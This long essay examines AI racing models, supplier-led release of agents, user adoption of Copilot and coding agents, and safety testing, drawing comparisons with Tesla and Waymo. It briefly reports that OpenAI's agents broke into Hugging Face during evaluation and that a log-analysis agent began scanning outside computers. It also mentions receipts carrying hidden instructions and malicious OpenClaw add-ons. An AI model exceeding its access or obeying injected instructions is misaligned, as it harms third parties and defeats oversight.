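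A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival succeeds, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e = 1$, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and the winner always succeeds, so each team's expected payoff is 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 0.595 and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. Its rival then has a reason to cut safety too.

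Both teams stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Each team's payoff is then 0.25, half of what it would be if both kept complete safety, but neither can do better by changing only its own safety level. Cutting to 0.4 would give a team about 0.238, and going back up to 0.6 would give it about 0.243.

The general result comes from weighing the gain from a small cut in safety against its cost. With $n$ teams, cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by about $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$. The cut also adds a risk of $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Setting the two equal gives

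$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Five teams in the same position would choose a safety level of 0.2, which makes disaster 80 percent likely. Halving the enmity between two teams would bring both back to complete safety. More surprisingly, information makes things worse. If the two teams in the example learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk rises from one half to two thirds.

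The model has no buyers, but it is easy to extend. Suppose buyers favour safer products enough to make up a share $b$ of the ground that a team loses by being careful. The winner is then the team with the highest $c - (1-b)s$, and the safety level becomes $\mu/(en(1-b))$, again up to 1. For the same two teams:

| Buyers' response to safety | $b$ | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
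| They penalise precautions | −0.25 | 0.40 | 60% |
| They ignore safety or cannot see it | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| They reward it a little | 0.25 | 0.67 | 33% |
| They make up half the lost ground | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0% |

In this extension, buyers can make both teams choose complete safety without canceling the whole advantage of cutting corners. But they have to be able to tell which product is safer and choose it, and supplier-driven deployment makes that harder.

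The model doesn't fit office software perfectly. No company wins the market for spreadsheet agents permanently, so the pressure to be first is probably weaker than in the model. But a company whose agent ruins a stranger's workbook may lose almost nothing, whereas a team that causes a disaster in the model loses everything.

### Newer work on racing

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 percent.

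Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model until the labs chose that speed, so neither figure is a finding. The more useful result compares two causes of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. Each lab wants the prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. The contest for the prize explains about 65 percent of the difference, or 44 percent if the labs' chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

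Gan also finds that one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. But Gan leaves customers out of the labs' payoffs, so cannot test whether demanding buyers would slow the labs.

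Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants race by repeatedly choosing between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

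The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants and found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had just done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The first pattern appeared in every version of the analysis, but the evidence for the second was weaker. Both patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment, and company boards may behave differently from participants in a game.

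*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that developers are caught in this kind of trap, where racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that the rewards of winning may be smaller than racers expect, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

### What society wanted from carmakers

ADVISORS, a European project on driver assistance, compared what suppliers and the public wanted. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, coordinated the project, which ran from April 2000 to December 2002. During the project, Wiethoff, Oei and colleagues (2002) wrote in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that most of the new systems came from technology push and that nobody had yet studied drivers' needs thoroughly.

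SWOV's *ADVISORS Final Publishable Report* (2003) describes how researchers interviewed 94 people by telephone, including officials, manufacturers and fleet managers, and surveyed 911 drivers in six countries. Experts then compared possible systems two at a time on nine criteria, giving the most weight to the safety of drivers and other people. The researchers repeated the ranking from the viewpoints of users, manufacturers and society, counting only the criteria that mattered to each group.

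Speed control that intervenes to stop a driver from speeding scored well on society's criteria, as did a package combining several kinds of assistance. The systems that scored well on manufacturers' criteria were navigation and "stop and go", which brakes and accelerates for the driver in slow traffic. The combined package scored poorly on manufacturers' criteria, although it ranked first overall. The project's researchers concluded that industry was not concentrating on the systems that powerful groups in society were asking for.

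Stop and go also did badly when the project tested it with cruise control in a driving simulator. In busy city traffic, drivers disliked the system and often overrode it. It drove faster and closer to the car in front than they would have chosen. Drivers also kept a less steady position in their lane, which the researchers took as a sign of reduced attention.

ADVISORS is good evidence that suppliers and society can want different things from the same technology. It is weaker evidence about safety on the road, because it ranked preferences and did not follow the systems manufacturers later sold. Experts rather than voters set the weights representing society's view, and at most 11 manufacturers answered the interview questions about traffic problems.

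### Would buyers have chosen better?

Drivers in the ADVISORS survey did not want the speed limiter either. They liked a system that warned them about speeding, but thought one that slowed the car would make driving less comfortable and no safer. On motorways, navigation accounted for about 43 percent of a package's appeal, price for 24 percent and speed control for 19 percent. If carmakers had followed demand, they would have built navigation systems, which they already preferred to build.

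A serious problem for the critics is that buyers can easily judge price and comfort but often can't judge safety, as with stability control, and may dislike the precautions that protect them. An agent that asks permission before every deletion is safer but more annoying than one that doesn't. If customers choose the less annoying agent, $b$ is negative and demand makes the race worse. Even well-informed buyers have little reason to pay for other people's safety.

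Trying a product can also change what people think of it. Wiethoff and colleagues report that in a Dutch trial of speed limiters, with 20 cars and 120 drivers, acceptance grew as people used the system. That supports offering some products before people ask for them, although a trial of 20 cars is very different from a default setting for millions of people.

Critics can reply that the hospital in the payroll example, unlike an ordinary car buyer, has staff who know the work and can write requirements and run tests. Buyers' checks matter most where such customers exist. Households also benefit if they later receive the same software with its faults corrected, but they lose that benefit when a supplier switches on a feature for everyone at once.

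Large suppliers also have reputations to protect, which can make them careful even when no specification requires it. Mitchell and colleagues noted in 2025 that technology companies were holding back agents that could make purchases on their own, because an agent connected to a bank account could empty it. Heavy spending commitments may even strengthen this motive. If Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its bills continue, a frightening failure could cost it a lot of money.

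Reputation works best as a safety check when customers know who caused the harm and can go elsewhere. An emptied bank account is easy to notice and makes news, unlike a wrong formula in a workbook. Even an owner who finds the error may keep the subscription because years of files depend on it.

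## The case that adoption, not release, determines the risk

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that the release of an AI system matters less than what happens afterwards, whereas the arguments for and against early release both treat release as the most important moment. They argue that AI does most of its good and harm once people use it, and that use spreads only as fast as people and organisations change, however quickly the models improve. If they are right, the main loss when a company releases an agent nobody wants is the company's own money.

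### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish building and releasing a technology from using it, and add a further stage, diffusion, in which whole industries rearrange their work around it. Diffusion is usually the slowest stage. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

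Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most damage. A bank or hospital that would bear the consequences of a failure has reason to try a system on minor work before trusting it with anything important. This caution protects the public even if the developer was careless. They also doubt that competition always erodes safety. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo prospered with a good safety record, while Cruise lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Where companies can leave other people to bear the consequences of failures, Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to step in, one industry at a time.

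One of their own examples shows how this protection can fail. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed it before outside researchers tested it at one hospital system and found that it missed about two thirds of sepsis cases. The hospitals had good reason to be careful, but they couldn't easily see how often the tool was wrong.

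A simple formula separates what the supplier controls from what users control. The expected number of harmful mistakes per week is

$$H = N \times a \times t \times f \times (1 - v)$$

where $N$ is the number of people who have the agent, $a$ the share who use it, $t$ the tasks each user gives it per week, $f$ its failure rate per task, and $v$ the share of failures that users catch in time. The supplier largely sets $N$ and $f$. Reluctant users keep $a$ and $t$ low and $v$ high.

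Suppose 100 million people have access to an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks. If 1 percent of them each give it ten tasks a week and catch half its failures, about 500 harmful mistakes get through each week. If use rises to 10 percent, the number rises to 5,000. If people also grow less careful and catch only a fifth of the failures, it reaches 8,000, even though the agent fails no more often than before.

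Suppliers can influence $a$ as well. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of free-plan users chose them on a given day. In August 2025 OpenAI began picking the model for its users automatically, so they could get a thinking model without changing their habits. Within days, Altman reported that the share had reached 7 percent.

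### Chatbots and coding agents

People clearly want chatbots. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,123 American adults in early 2025, 34 percent said they had ever used ChatGPT, about twice the share in 2023. That figure includes people who tried it once and gave up, so daily use is a better guide. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 440 million daily users in February 2026, compared with 82 million for Google's Gemini and about six million for Microsoft's Copilot app, according to UC Today's *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams*. Most of ChatGPT's users had to seek it out, whereas Microsoft put Copilot in front of people who already used Windows.

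Microsoft led in sales to businesses, although it was far behind among people choosing for themselves. In early 2026 it had 15 million paid Copilot seats, or licences for individual employees. TechFinitive's *Microsoft is pushing Copilot AI hard; figures suggest users are less convinced* reports that Microsoft put OpenAI's comparable total at seven million and Google's at about eight million. Microsoft already had contracts with many of its business customers, which may partly explain why it did better with them than with individuals.

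Programmers have adopted agents quickly. On GitHub, developers propose changes to shared code by opening pull requests, which colleagues can review before accepting them. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) reported that one in three pull requests on GitHub involved an agent. By October agents were opening more than a third of them, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and the number they generated had grown sixfold in six months. If the number opened by people had stayed constant, the agents' share would have been about 8 percent at the start of that period.

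These figures do not show how much of the work was good, because a pull request is only a proposal and one developer can have an agent open dozens. Payment is better evidence. Microsoft (2026) reported 4.7 million paid subscribers to GitHub Copilot in January, up 75 percent from a year earlier. GitHub later began charging by use, and credit spending on its agentic features has since more than doubled. Developers have also sought out rival tools. Windows Latest's *Copilot is everywhere in Windows 11, but almost nobody is paying* (2026) reports that two of them, Cursor and Claude Code, have grown faster than GitHub's.

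Coding agents are therefore no longer ahead of demand, at least for the tasks that developers pay them to do.

### What people would let an agent do

There is much less evidence about agents that shop, book or send messages for private individuals. In January 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that people could now buy things inside the Copilot app. He named three payment and shopping partners but didn't say how many purchases people had made. Google's auto browse is still open only to subscribers. Until companies publish more data on how people use these agents, researchers have to rely on surveys of what people would accept.

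Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, asked 126 drivers, nearly all of them in Germany, how much they would let an in-car agent do. The drivers considered 14 functions and chose from five levels of autonomy for each:

- At level 0, the driver does the task without help.
- At level 1, the system offers suggestions.
- At level 2, it acts once the driver approves.
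- At level 3, it acts unless the driver objects.
- At level 4, it simply acts.

Drivers could pick more than one level for a function. About three quarters of their choices were levels 0 to 2, where nothing happens until the driver acts or agrees. The average level was highest for giving a weather update (2.77) and adapting the interior lighting (2.48), and lowest for starting a film (0.53). Sending a text message averaged 1.15 and setting off averaged 1.07.

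Danger only partly explained how much autonomy drivers chose. They tended to choose less for functions they thought risky, embarrassing or intrusive, but they would give an agent slightly more freedom to overtake another car (1.48) than to change the song (1.11). Differences between functions accounted for only 20 percent of the variation in their answers, and differences in how much autonomy people wanted in general accounted for another 20 percent. The remaining 60 percent was a mixture of individual tastes about particular functions and noise. The researchers could roughly rank functions by how much autonomy people wanted, but could not reliably predict what any one driver would choose. A single setting for everyone would therefore give the agent more autonomy than many drivers want, and less than others want.

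The drivers were answering questions about imagined agents, with no description of the traffic or the occasion. They may want more autonomy once they have tried it, as the researchers acknowledge and as happened with speed limiters in the Dutch trial. But the survey suggests that in 2026 people want agents that ask first. An agent that acts without asking is ahead of what most of these drivers wanted, even if they would welcome a more modest version.

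### Who pays for Copilot, and who uses it

Agents in office software have the best-documented sales and some of the most disputed usage figures. Microsoft charges large companies $30 per employee per month for the full version of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can use a worker's emails, files and meetings. In July 2026 news sites reported that fewer than 4.5 percent of commercial Microsoft 365 customers paid for it. Windows Latest credited the figure to an unnamed industry report, but Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* shows that it comes from dividing more than 20 million paid Copilot seats by more than 450 million commercial seats.

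Microsoft had published both numbers itself. It gave the 450 million in January, and Microsoft (2026) gave the 20 million on its April earnings call. The result is a share of seats rather than customers, since a single customer may hold hundreds of thousands of seats. It was also about to go out of date:

| Earnings call (2026) | Paid Copilot seats | Share of 450 million |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 15 million | 3.3% |
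| 29 April | over 20 million | 4.4% |
| 29 July | over 30 million | 6.7% |

The true share in July was probably a little lower, because total seats were growing by about 6 percent a year. The count also leaves out home subscribers and office workers who use only the free Copilot Chat, as Foley (2026) noted when the first figure came out. Microsoft said in January that it had "multiples more" of those chat users than paid seats.

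Employers buy the seats, and their staff then decide whether to use them. Outside estimates of use are low. Digital Trends cites surveys that put weekly use at 20 to 30 percent of paid seats, which would have been four to six million people in April, or roughly 1 percent of all commercial seats. Citi Research estimated that only 10 percent of paid seats were in use, according to TechFinitive. Microsoft disputed this and said that most were. But Holmes, in *Applied AI*, reports that Nadella and his deputies had warned that many employees with paid seats hardly used them, and that Microsoft offered some large customers money for training.

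People who had Copilot did not necessarily prefer it, and they increasingly turned to other companies' AI. In a survey of more than 150,000 Americans, the share of Copilot subscribers who used it as a main option fell from 18.8 percent to 11.5 percent between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Infinity Compliance's *Microsoft’s pivotal AI product is running into big problems*.

The survey predates Microsoft's decision to make the agent the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and the company's later figures are much better. In July it reported that Copilot's average weekly engagement matched that of Outlook and Teams, and in October that daily users had grown by nearly 50 percent in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. Microsoft did not explain what "engagement" measures. It may describe how often people use Copilot once they have started, in which case many seats could still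 be unused. Growth rates also don't show how many users there were to begin with. In January Nadella said daily users of the Copilot app had nearly tripled in a year, and Sensor Tower then put them at about six million.

Payment by use should be more informative than seat sales, because the bill rises only when somebody gives an agent work. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers spending credits this way grew by more than 75 percent in the third quarter. But Microsoft plans to turn on this kind of billing by default for some business licences, after which a larger bill will be weaker evidence that a customer wanted more. Seat sales are also becoming harder to interpret. Microsoft began limiting the free Copilot Chat in November (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses*), so some employers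 may now buy seats to keep what their staff already had.

Office agents were clearly ahead of demand when Microsoft first sold them, but by late 2026 demand had partly caught up. The speed of this change poses a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Paid seats doubled in six months, and Microsoft says customers now take days rather than months to get more than 80 percent of their users active each month. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that someone who asks Copilot one question a month counts as active, which is very different from reorganising an office around agents. The formula supports this answer, since such a person adds to $a$ but hardly to $t$.

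Some buyers did hesitate, as the theory predicts. NHS England ran a trial before it began giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff. Microsoft reports that Copilot saved employees in the trial an average of 43 minutes a day. That is a reason to buy the software, but it doesn't show how often Copilot made mistakes.

### Why companies hold agents back

Reluctance to use agents is a good safeguard only if people hold back most where an agent is most likely to do damage. Low use might instead reflect habit, price or poor quality. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) offers some evidence that people do hold back in response to risk. The researchers interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about how they use AI to develop software, and rated each company from 0 to 5 according to the most advanced use in its regular work.

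Seven of the 12 companies were at level 1, where the employer provides AI assistants. Four were at level 2, where agents handle limited tasks such as reviewing code or analysing error logs, and one was at level 3, where several agents divide a larger job. None let agents build complete software (level 4) or monitor and repair it by themselves (level 5). But four of the 12 had gone further in experiments than in regular work, so they knew the agents could do more and had chosen not to rely on them yet.

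One of the four companies, which works under safety regulation, built a group of agents that broke down possible malfunctions, judged how severe each would be and produced a table of safety requirements. The company kept this as an experiment because its safety work requires documented limits on how a tool behaves, and it could not provide them for a system that may answer differently each time.

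The researchers trace such decisions to two problems. First, agents often lack information because companies scatter their knowledge across old documents, use their own programming languages, or forbid confidential files from leaving the building. Second, no automatic check can establish that an agent's work does what its user intended. Tests catch some errors in code, but a program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing. People therefore have to check the work, and one company required two reviewers. Two participants said that for complex or unusual tasks, they could write the code themselves faster than they could check and correct the agent's.

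This supports the third view better than any sales figure. At the level 2 companies, people or tests could check the agents' work before it went any further, and the agents could still be very useful. One of these companies reported that agents reviewing its code had cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours.

However, the researchers warn that human review becomes harder to sustain as agents produce more, and some participants feared losing track of their own code. In the formula, a rise in $t$ can therefore lower $v$. This is a practical worry because agents' pull requests on GitHub have grown sixfold and the number of reviewers has not grown as much.

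The researchers recruited a small sample through professional networks that favour people who know AI well. They also relied on participants' accounts and did not watch them work. Careless companies may be common but absent from the study.

### An unsafe agent that people wanted

If reluctance to use AI agents keeps people safe, an agent they are eager to use should worry us more than one they ignore. People were eager to use OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 as free, open-source software. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and can read email, edit files and run commands. People had to install it themselves, which took some technical skill, because no supplier bundled it with other products or switched it on for them. So many people installed it in early 2026 that it became one of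 the fastest-growing projects on GitHub.

Its security problems appeared almost as quickly. At the end of January its developers fixed a flaw that let an attacker take control of the agent of anyone who clicked a malicious link. Days later the firm Koi Security found that 341 of the 2,857 add-ons it examined on ClawHub, a site where users share skills for the agent, were malicious, or about one in eight. Many tried to steal passwords. Some users had also left their agents open to anyone on the internet.

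OpenClaw's users had asked for the access that made it both useful and dangerous. If they had written the specification themselves, they would have listed the same powers, so critics of supplier-led release can't assume that waiting for users to ask would have produced a safer agent.

OpenClaw fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that harm depends on adoption, but it weakens their argument that people's reluctance to adopt limits the risk. The agent would have exposed nobody if nobody had installed it. But the average person's reluctance offered little protection, because the first people to install a new agent are the least reluctant, and their inboxes also hold messages from other people, who had no say. Reluctance didn't delay adoption much either, since the rush took weeks. Microsoft, a large supplier, followed user demand, and by July it had introduced an always-on personal agent for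 businesses that runs on OpenClaw.

### Harm that does not wait for customers

The theory also fits deliberate misuse badly. The formula counts accidents, which grow with the number of ordinary users, but an attacker needs only one copy of a capable agent, however few other people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor propose strengthening defences where attacks land. Email filters, for example, can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. This works well against familiar attacks, but it is harder to rely on when a model can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems, as OpenAI says Astra can, unless defenders get to use such models first.

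A model can cause harm without being released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own evaluation, and a developer can keep its most powerful models for internal use. The theory that adoption determines the risk assumes that adopters hesitate because they would suffer from a failure. Even if a laboratory counts as the first adopter of its own model, it has strong reasons to use its newest model immediately, and Hugging Face had no part in the decision.

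The third view is therefore a good guide to one large class of risk, the ordinary mistakes agents make at work. It explains why Copilot's default setting did not turn all 450 million seats into users, and why engineers who had seen agents do impressive things still refused to give them safety work. It also corrects the other two views by including in any estimate of harm how much people use agents and how well they check the results. But it works only as long as the people deciding whether to use an agent can judge its risks and would bear most of them.

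Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some dangers don't depend on adoption. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with members of the AI Futures Project, the two sides agree that a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI inside a company, would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Slow adoption by customers would not prevent one.

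## Effects on safety testing

People can judge an agent's risks only if somebody has tested it on the kind of work they will give it. Engineers who make aircraft controls, railway signals and medical devices have an established procedure for such tests, which starts by defining what the product is for. A developer that releases a product before anyone has settled on a use for it has trouble with this first step, and therefore with every later step.

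### From intended use to release

Consider an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets.

1. The maker states an intended use, such as giving painkillers to adults on a hospital ward.
2. Its engineers list the hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm. The pump might deliver the drug too fast, or stop without sounding an alarm.
3. They define the operational design domain, including which drugs the pump may carry and how long it may run on its battery.
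4. They set an acceptable failure rate for each hazard, and the worse the harm, the lower the rate. If the basic design cannot meet it, they add a safety function, such as a valve that closes when the flow exceeds a limit.
5. They test the pump throughout its domain, especially near the edges.
6. A manager with the power to refuse compares the results with the acceptable rates and decides whether to release the pump.

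Each step depends on the answer to the previous one. The engineers cannot set a maximum safe speed until they know whether the patients are adults or newborn babies, and without that limit they have nothing to test against.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, applied this reasoning to general-purpose AI models such as GPT-3. Auditors were mostly measuring general properties of AI systems without saying where anyone would use them, and general-purpose models had so many possible uses that assessing their risks was "intractable". Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. Khlaaf proposed a separate risk assessment for each intended use, based on a written description of the application, the people involved, the system's data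 and connections, and what the system could damage.

Khlaaf also distinguishes safety from doing what the user wants, because a system that follows its instructions perfectly can still harm someone else. Even with a written domain, it is hard to set an acceptable rate for a kind of failure that nobody has seen. Engineers also cannot verify a model as they would ordinary code, because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

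Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complained in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that policymakers and even many critics of AI took for granted that the systems on sale worked. They examined 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 and sorted them into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, problems that appeared after deployment, and false or misleading claims.

In some of these cases the supplier and the customer had different uses in mind, and a supplier that defines the intended use after a failure can describe almost any failure as misuse. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face recognition software on members of Congress at its default setting, the software wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should accept only matches with at least 95 or 99 percent confidence. But it had promoted the product with thresholds of 80 or 85 percent,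 and at least one police customer said it had not known it needed to change the setting.

Raji and colleagues collected only failures, so their cases show how AI systems go wrong but not how often. Their paper is also dated. They called the fear of losing control of an autonomous agent "extremely premature", but AI agents have since broken into other organisations' computers. Today's systems also do much more of what their makers promise, which makes testing harder in one respect, because a more capable system has more uses to test.

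### An expenses agent and a browser agent

Suppose a developer builds an agent that only files expense claims. It reads a receipt, fills in the company's form and puts the claim in a manager's queue. The main hazards are a wrong amount, a duplicate claim, and a receipt with hidden instructions for the agent to do something else. The developer limits the agent to receipts under €500 written in either of two languages, and has it pass anything else to a person.

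The company decides that it can tolerate one wrong payment in 10,000 claims. If managers catch 80 percent of the wrong claims, the agent may get one claim in 2,000 wrong. To show this, by the rule of three, the developer needs about 6,000 test claims without an error. It can take them from last year's files, where accountants have already established the right answers. The manager who decides on release can then compare the test result with the limit.

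Suppose a developer offers an agent that "does anything in your browser". The hazards depend on which accounts the user has open, which could include a newsletter, a bank and a medical record. The agent works across the whole web, which other people change every day. The acceptable failure rate varies by task, because a wrong bank transfer may do far more harm than a wrong restaurant booking. If the developer thinks of 200 kinds of task and wants to show that each fails less than once in 10,000 times, it needs about six million runs. Users will also combine tasks, and testing every pair to the same standard would take almost 600 million runs.

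A very large test can still mislead if the developer guesses wrong about what people will do. The overall failure rate is

$$F = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of tasks that are of kind $i$, and $f_i$ is the agent's failure rate on them. Suppose the agent fails on one payment in 1,000 and on one in 100,000 of all other tasks. If the developer assumes that 1 percent of tasks will be payments, the overall rate is about one in 50,000. If users in fact make payments 20 percent of the time, it is about one in 4,800. Failures are then ten times as common as the test predicted, although the software is the same. A developer with established customers can measure these shares, but one that is ahead of demand has to guess them.

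A developer does not have to test every use if it can limit the damage from all of them. Ordinary code outside the model can block any payment until the user confirms it, and engineers can check that code thoroughly without predicting every use. This is a safety function, like a valve on a pump. It works best for actions that software can easily recognise, such as pressing a "pay" button, and less well for actions such as sending an email that agrees to the wrong terms.

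The expenses agent is easy to test because its developer committed to a narrow use, and it would be just as easy to test if no customer had asked for it. Building ahead of demand makes testing harder mainly when the developer leaves the use open, which is more likely when it doesn't yet know what people want.

### Requirements that teams discover late

Even teams with paying customers often do not know in advance what an agent should do. For *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 people who develop agents in Europe, Canada and the United States. They found that teams usually outline the need, build a first version, watch how it behaves, revise the requirements, and repeat the cycle. By the end, the requirements have often become a list of behaviours the team will or will not accept.

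Some of the most important requirements came from failures. One team's agent, built to analyse log files, began writing scripts to scan computers outside the organisation. In response, a participant proposed completely rewriting the agent's instructions. Another team reviewed its agent's failures, added a requirement that the agent not express unfounded confidence, and delayed the release.

This weakens the argument that a buyer's specification would solve the problem. At least 23 of the 36 participants built agents for outside clients, and the requirements still changed as they worked. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the agents themselves, which may respond differently to the same request, and it would remain if developers waited for customers to ask. However, at least one team with a small, well-defined project wrote a simple specification at the start and found that it was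 nearly right.

Clients provided a final check. Several participants described testing an agent on difficult cases before a person approved it, and one said that the client had the final say after seeing the results. When a supplier switches on an agent for people who never ordered it, no client reviews the results and decides whether to approve it. Users then do part of the testing themselves, and may discover a missing requirement when the agent damages one of their files.

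The study provides limited evidence about safety because the researchers recruited many participants through their own contacts, relied on interviews, and did not measure whether the finished agents were safer. One participant also said that their team often had a language model write the test cases. This is worrying because such tests may omit the same situations that the agent handles badly.

### How Tesla and Waymo released their cars

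Tesla and Waymo both developed automated driving well before most drivers or passengers had asked for it, but they released it differently. Tesla's system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), assists drivers on city streets and motorways, but they must watch the road throughout. Tesla began selling full self-driving as a future feature in 2016, so some owners paid for it years before they could use it.

In October 2020 Tesla gave a test version of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software to a small group of owners. A year later it began admitting others whose driving scored well on measures that the car recorded. In November 2022 it opened the system to everyone in North America who had bought it, and in spring 2024 it offered American owners of compatible cars a free month's trial. By late 2025 Tesla reported that its customers had driven more than six billion miles with FSD.

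Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, runs driverless taxis. It started carrying selected members of the public near Phoenix in 2017, with a trained employee in the driver's seat. In October 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. It began carrying paying passengers throughout San Francisco in 2023 and opened to everyone in Los Angeles in 2024. In 2025 it expanded to Austin and Atlanta and began taking public passengers on freeways. By September 2025 its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver.

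Both companies therefore released their systems in stages. Tesla at first limited who could use its system, but let those people use it on a huge variety of roads. It relied on each driver to notice when the system could not handle a situation. Waymo limited where its cars could go, so its engineers could map and test each area before adding the next. It could do this without any request from passengers because it owned the cars and chose the roads.

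In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into about 2.9 million Teslas after collecting reports of 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes cars that drove through red lights or turned into oncoming traffic, in some cases with little notice to the driver. NHTSA is examining whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene. By December it had counted at least 80 violations, according to 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla’s FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*.

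Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to think the fault might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. Khlaaf points out that software failures are usually systematic, meaning they recur under the same circumstances. A fault that depends on one kind of junction would not show up in millions of miles driven elsewhere, so a test has to include that kind of junction.

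Another inquiry concerns fog, dust and glare. FSD relies on cameras, and a separate part of the software should detect when poor visibility impairs them and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the poor conditions, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact.

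The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an improved warning system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. The company learned from use, but only after a failure in conditions that every driver encounters and that a list of hazards should include.

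NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026) asked Tesla which conditions FSD cannot recognise, how far away it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and what tests the company ran before and after it began to drop radar in 2021. Testing should answer these questions before release. Tesla may have good answers, but millions of people already had the system before the regulator knew those answers.

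NHTSA had three open inquiries into FSD by March 2026, including one into how Tesla reports crashes, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Tesla has started a robotaxi service, and in October 2026 NHTSA began considering a petition about it. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four alleged incidents and no crashes.

Waymo's cars have also failed within their smaller domain. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Austin's school district then reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses many times, including after the company updated their software. School buses are a normal part of the streets Waymo had chosen. A written domain helps engineers find its hazards, but they can still miss one or fail to fix it.

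### Why the crash rates are hard to compare

Waymo's researchers compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The independent comparison by IIHS also favoured Waymo's cars. In November 2025 Tesla reported that drivers using FSD had a major collision about once every five million miles, compared with about once every 700,000 miles for American drivers in general.

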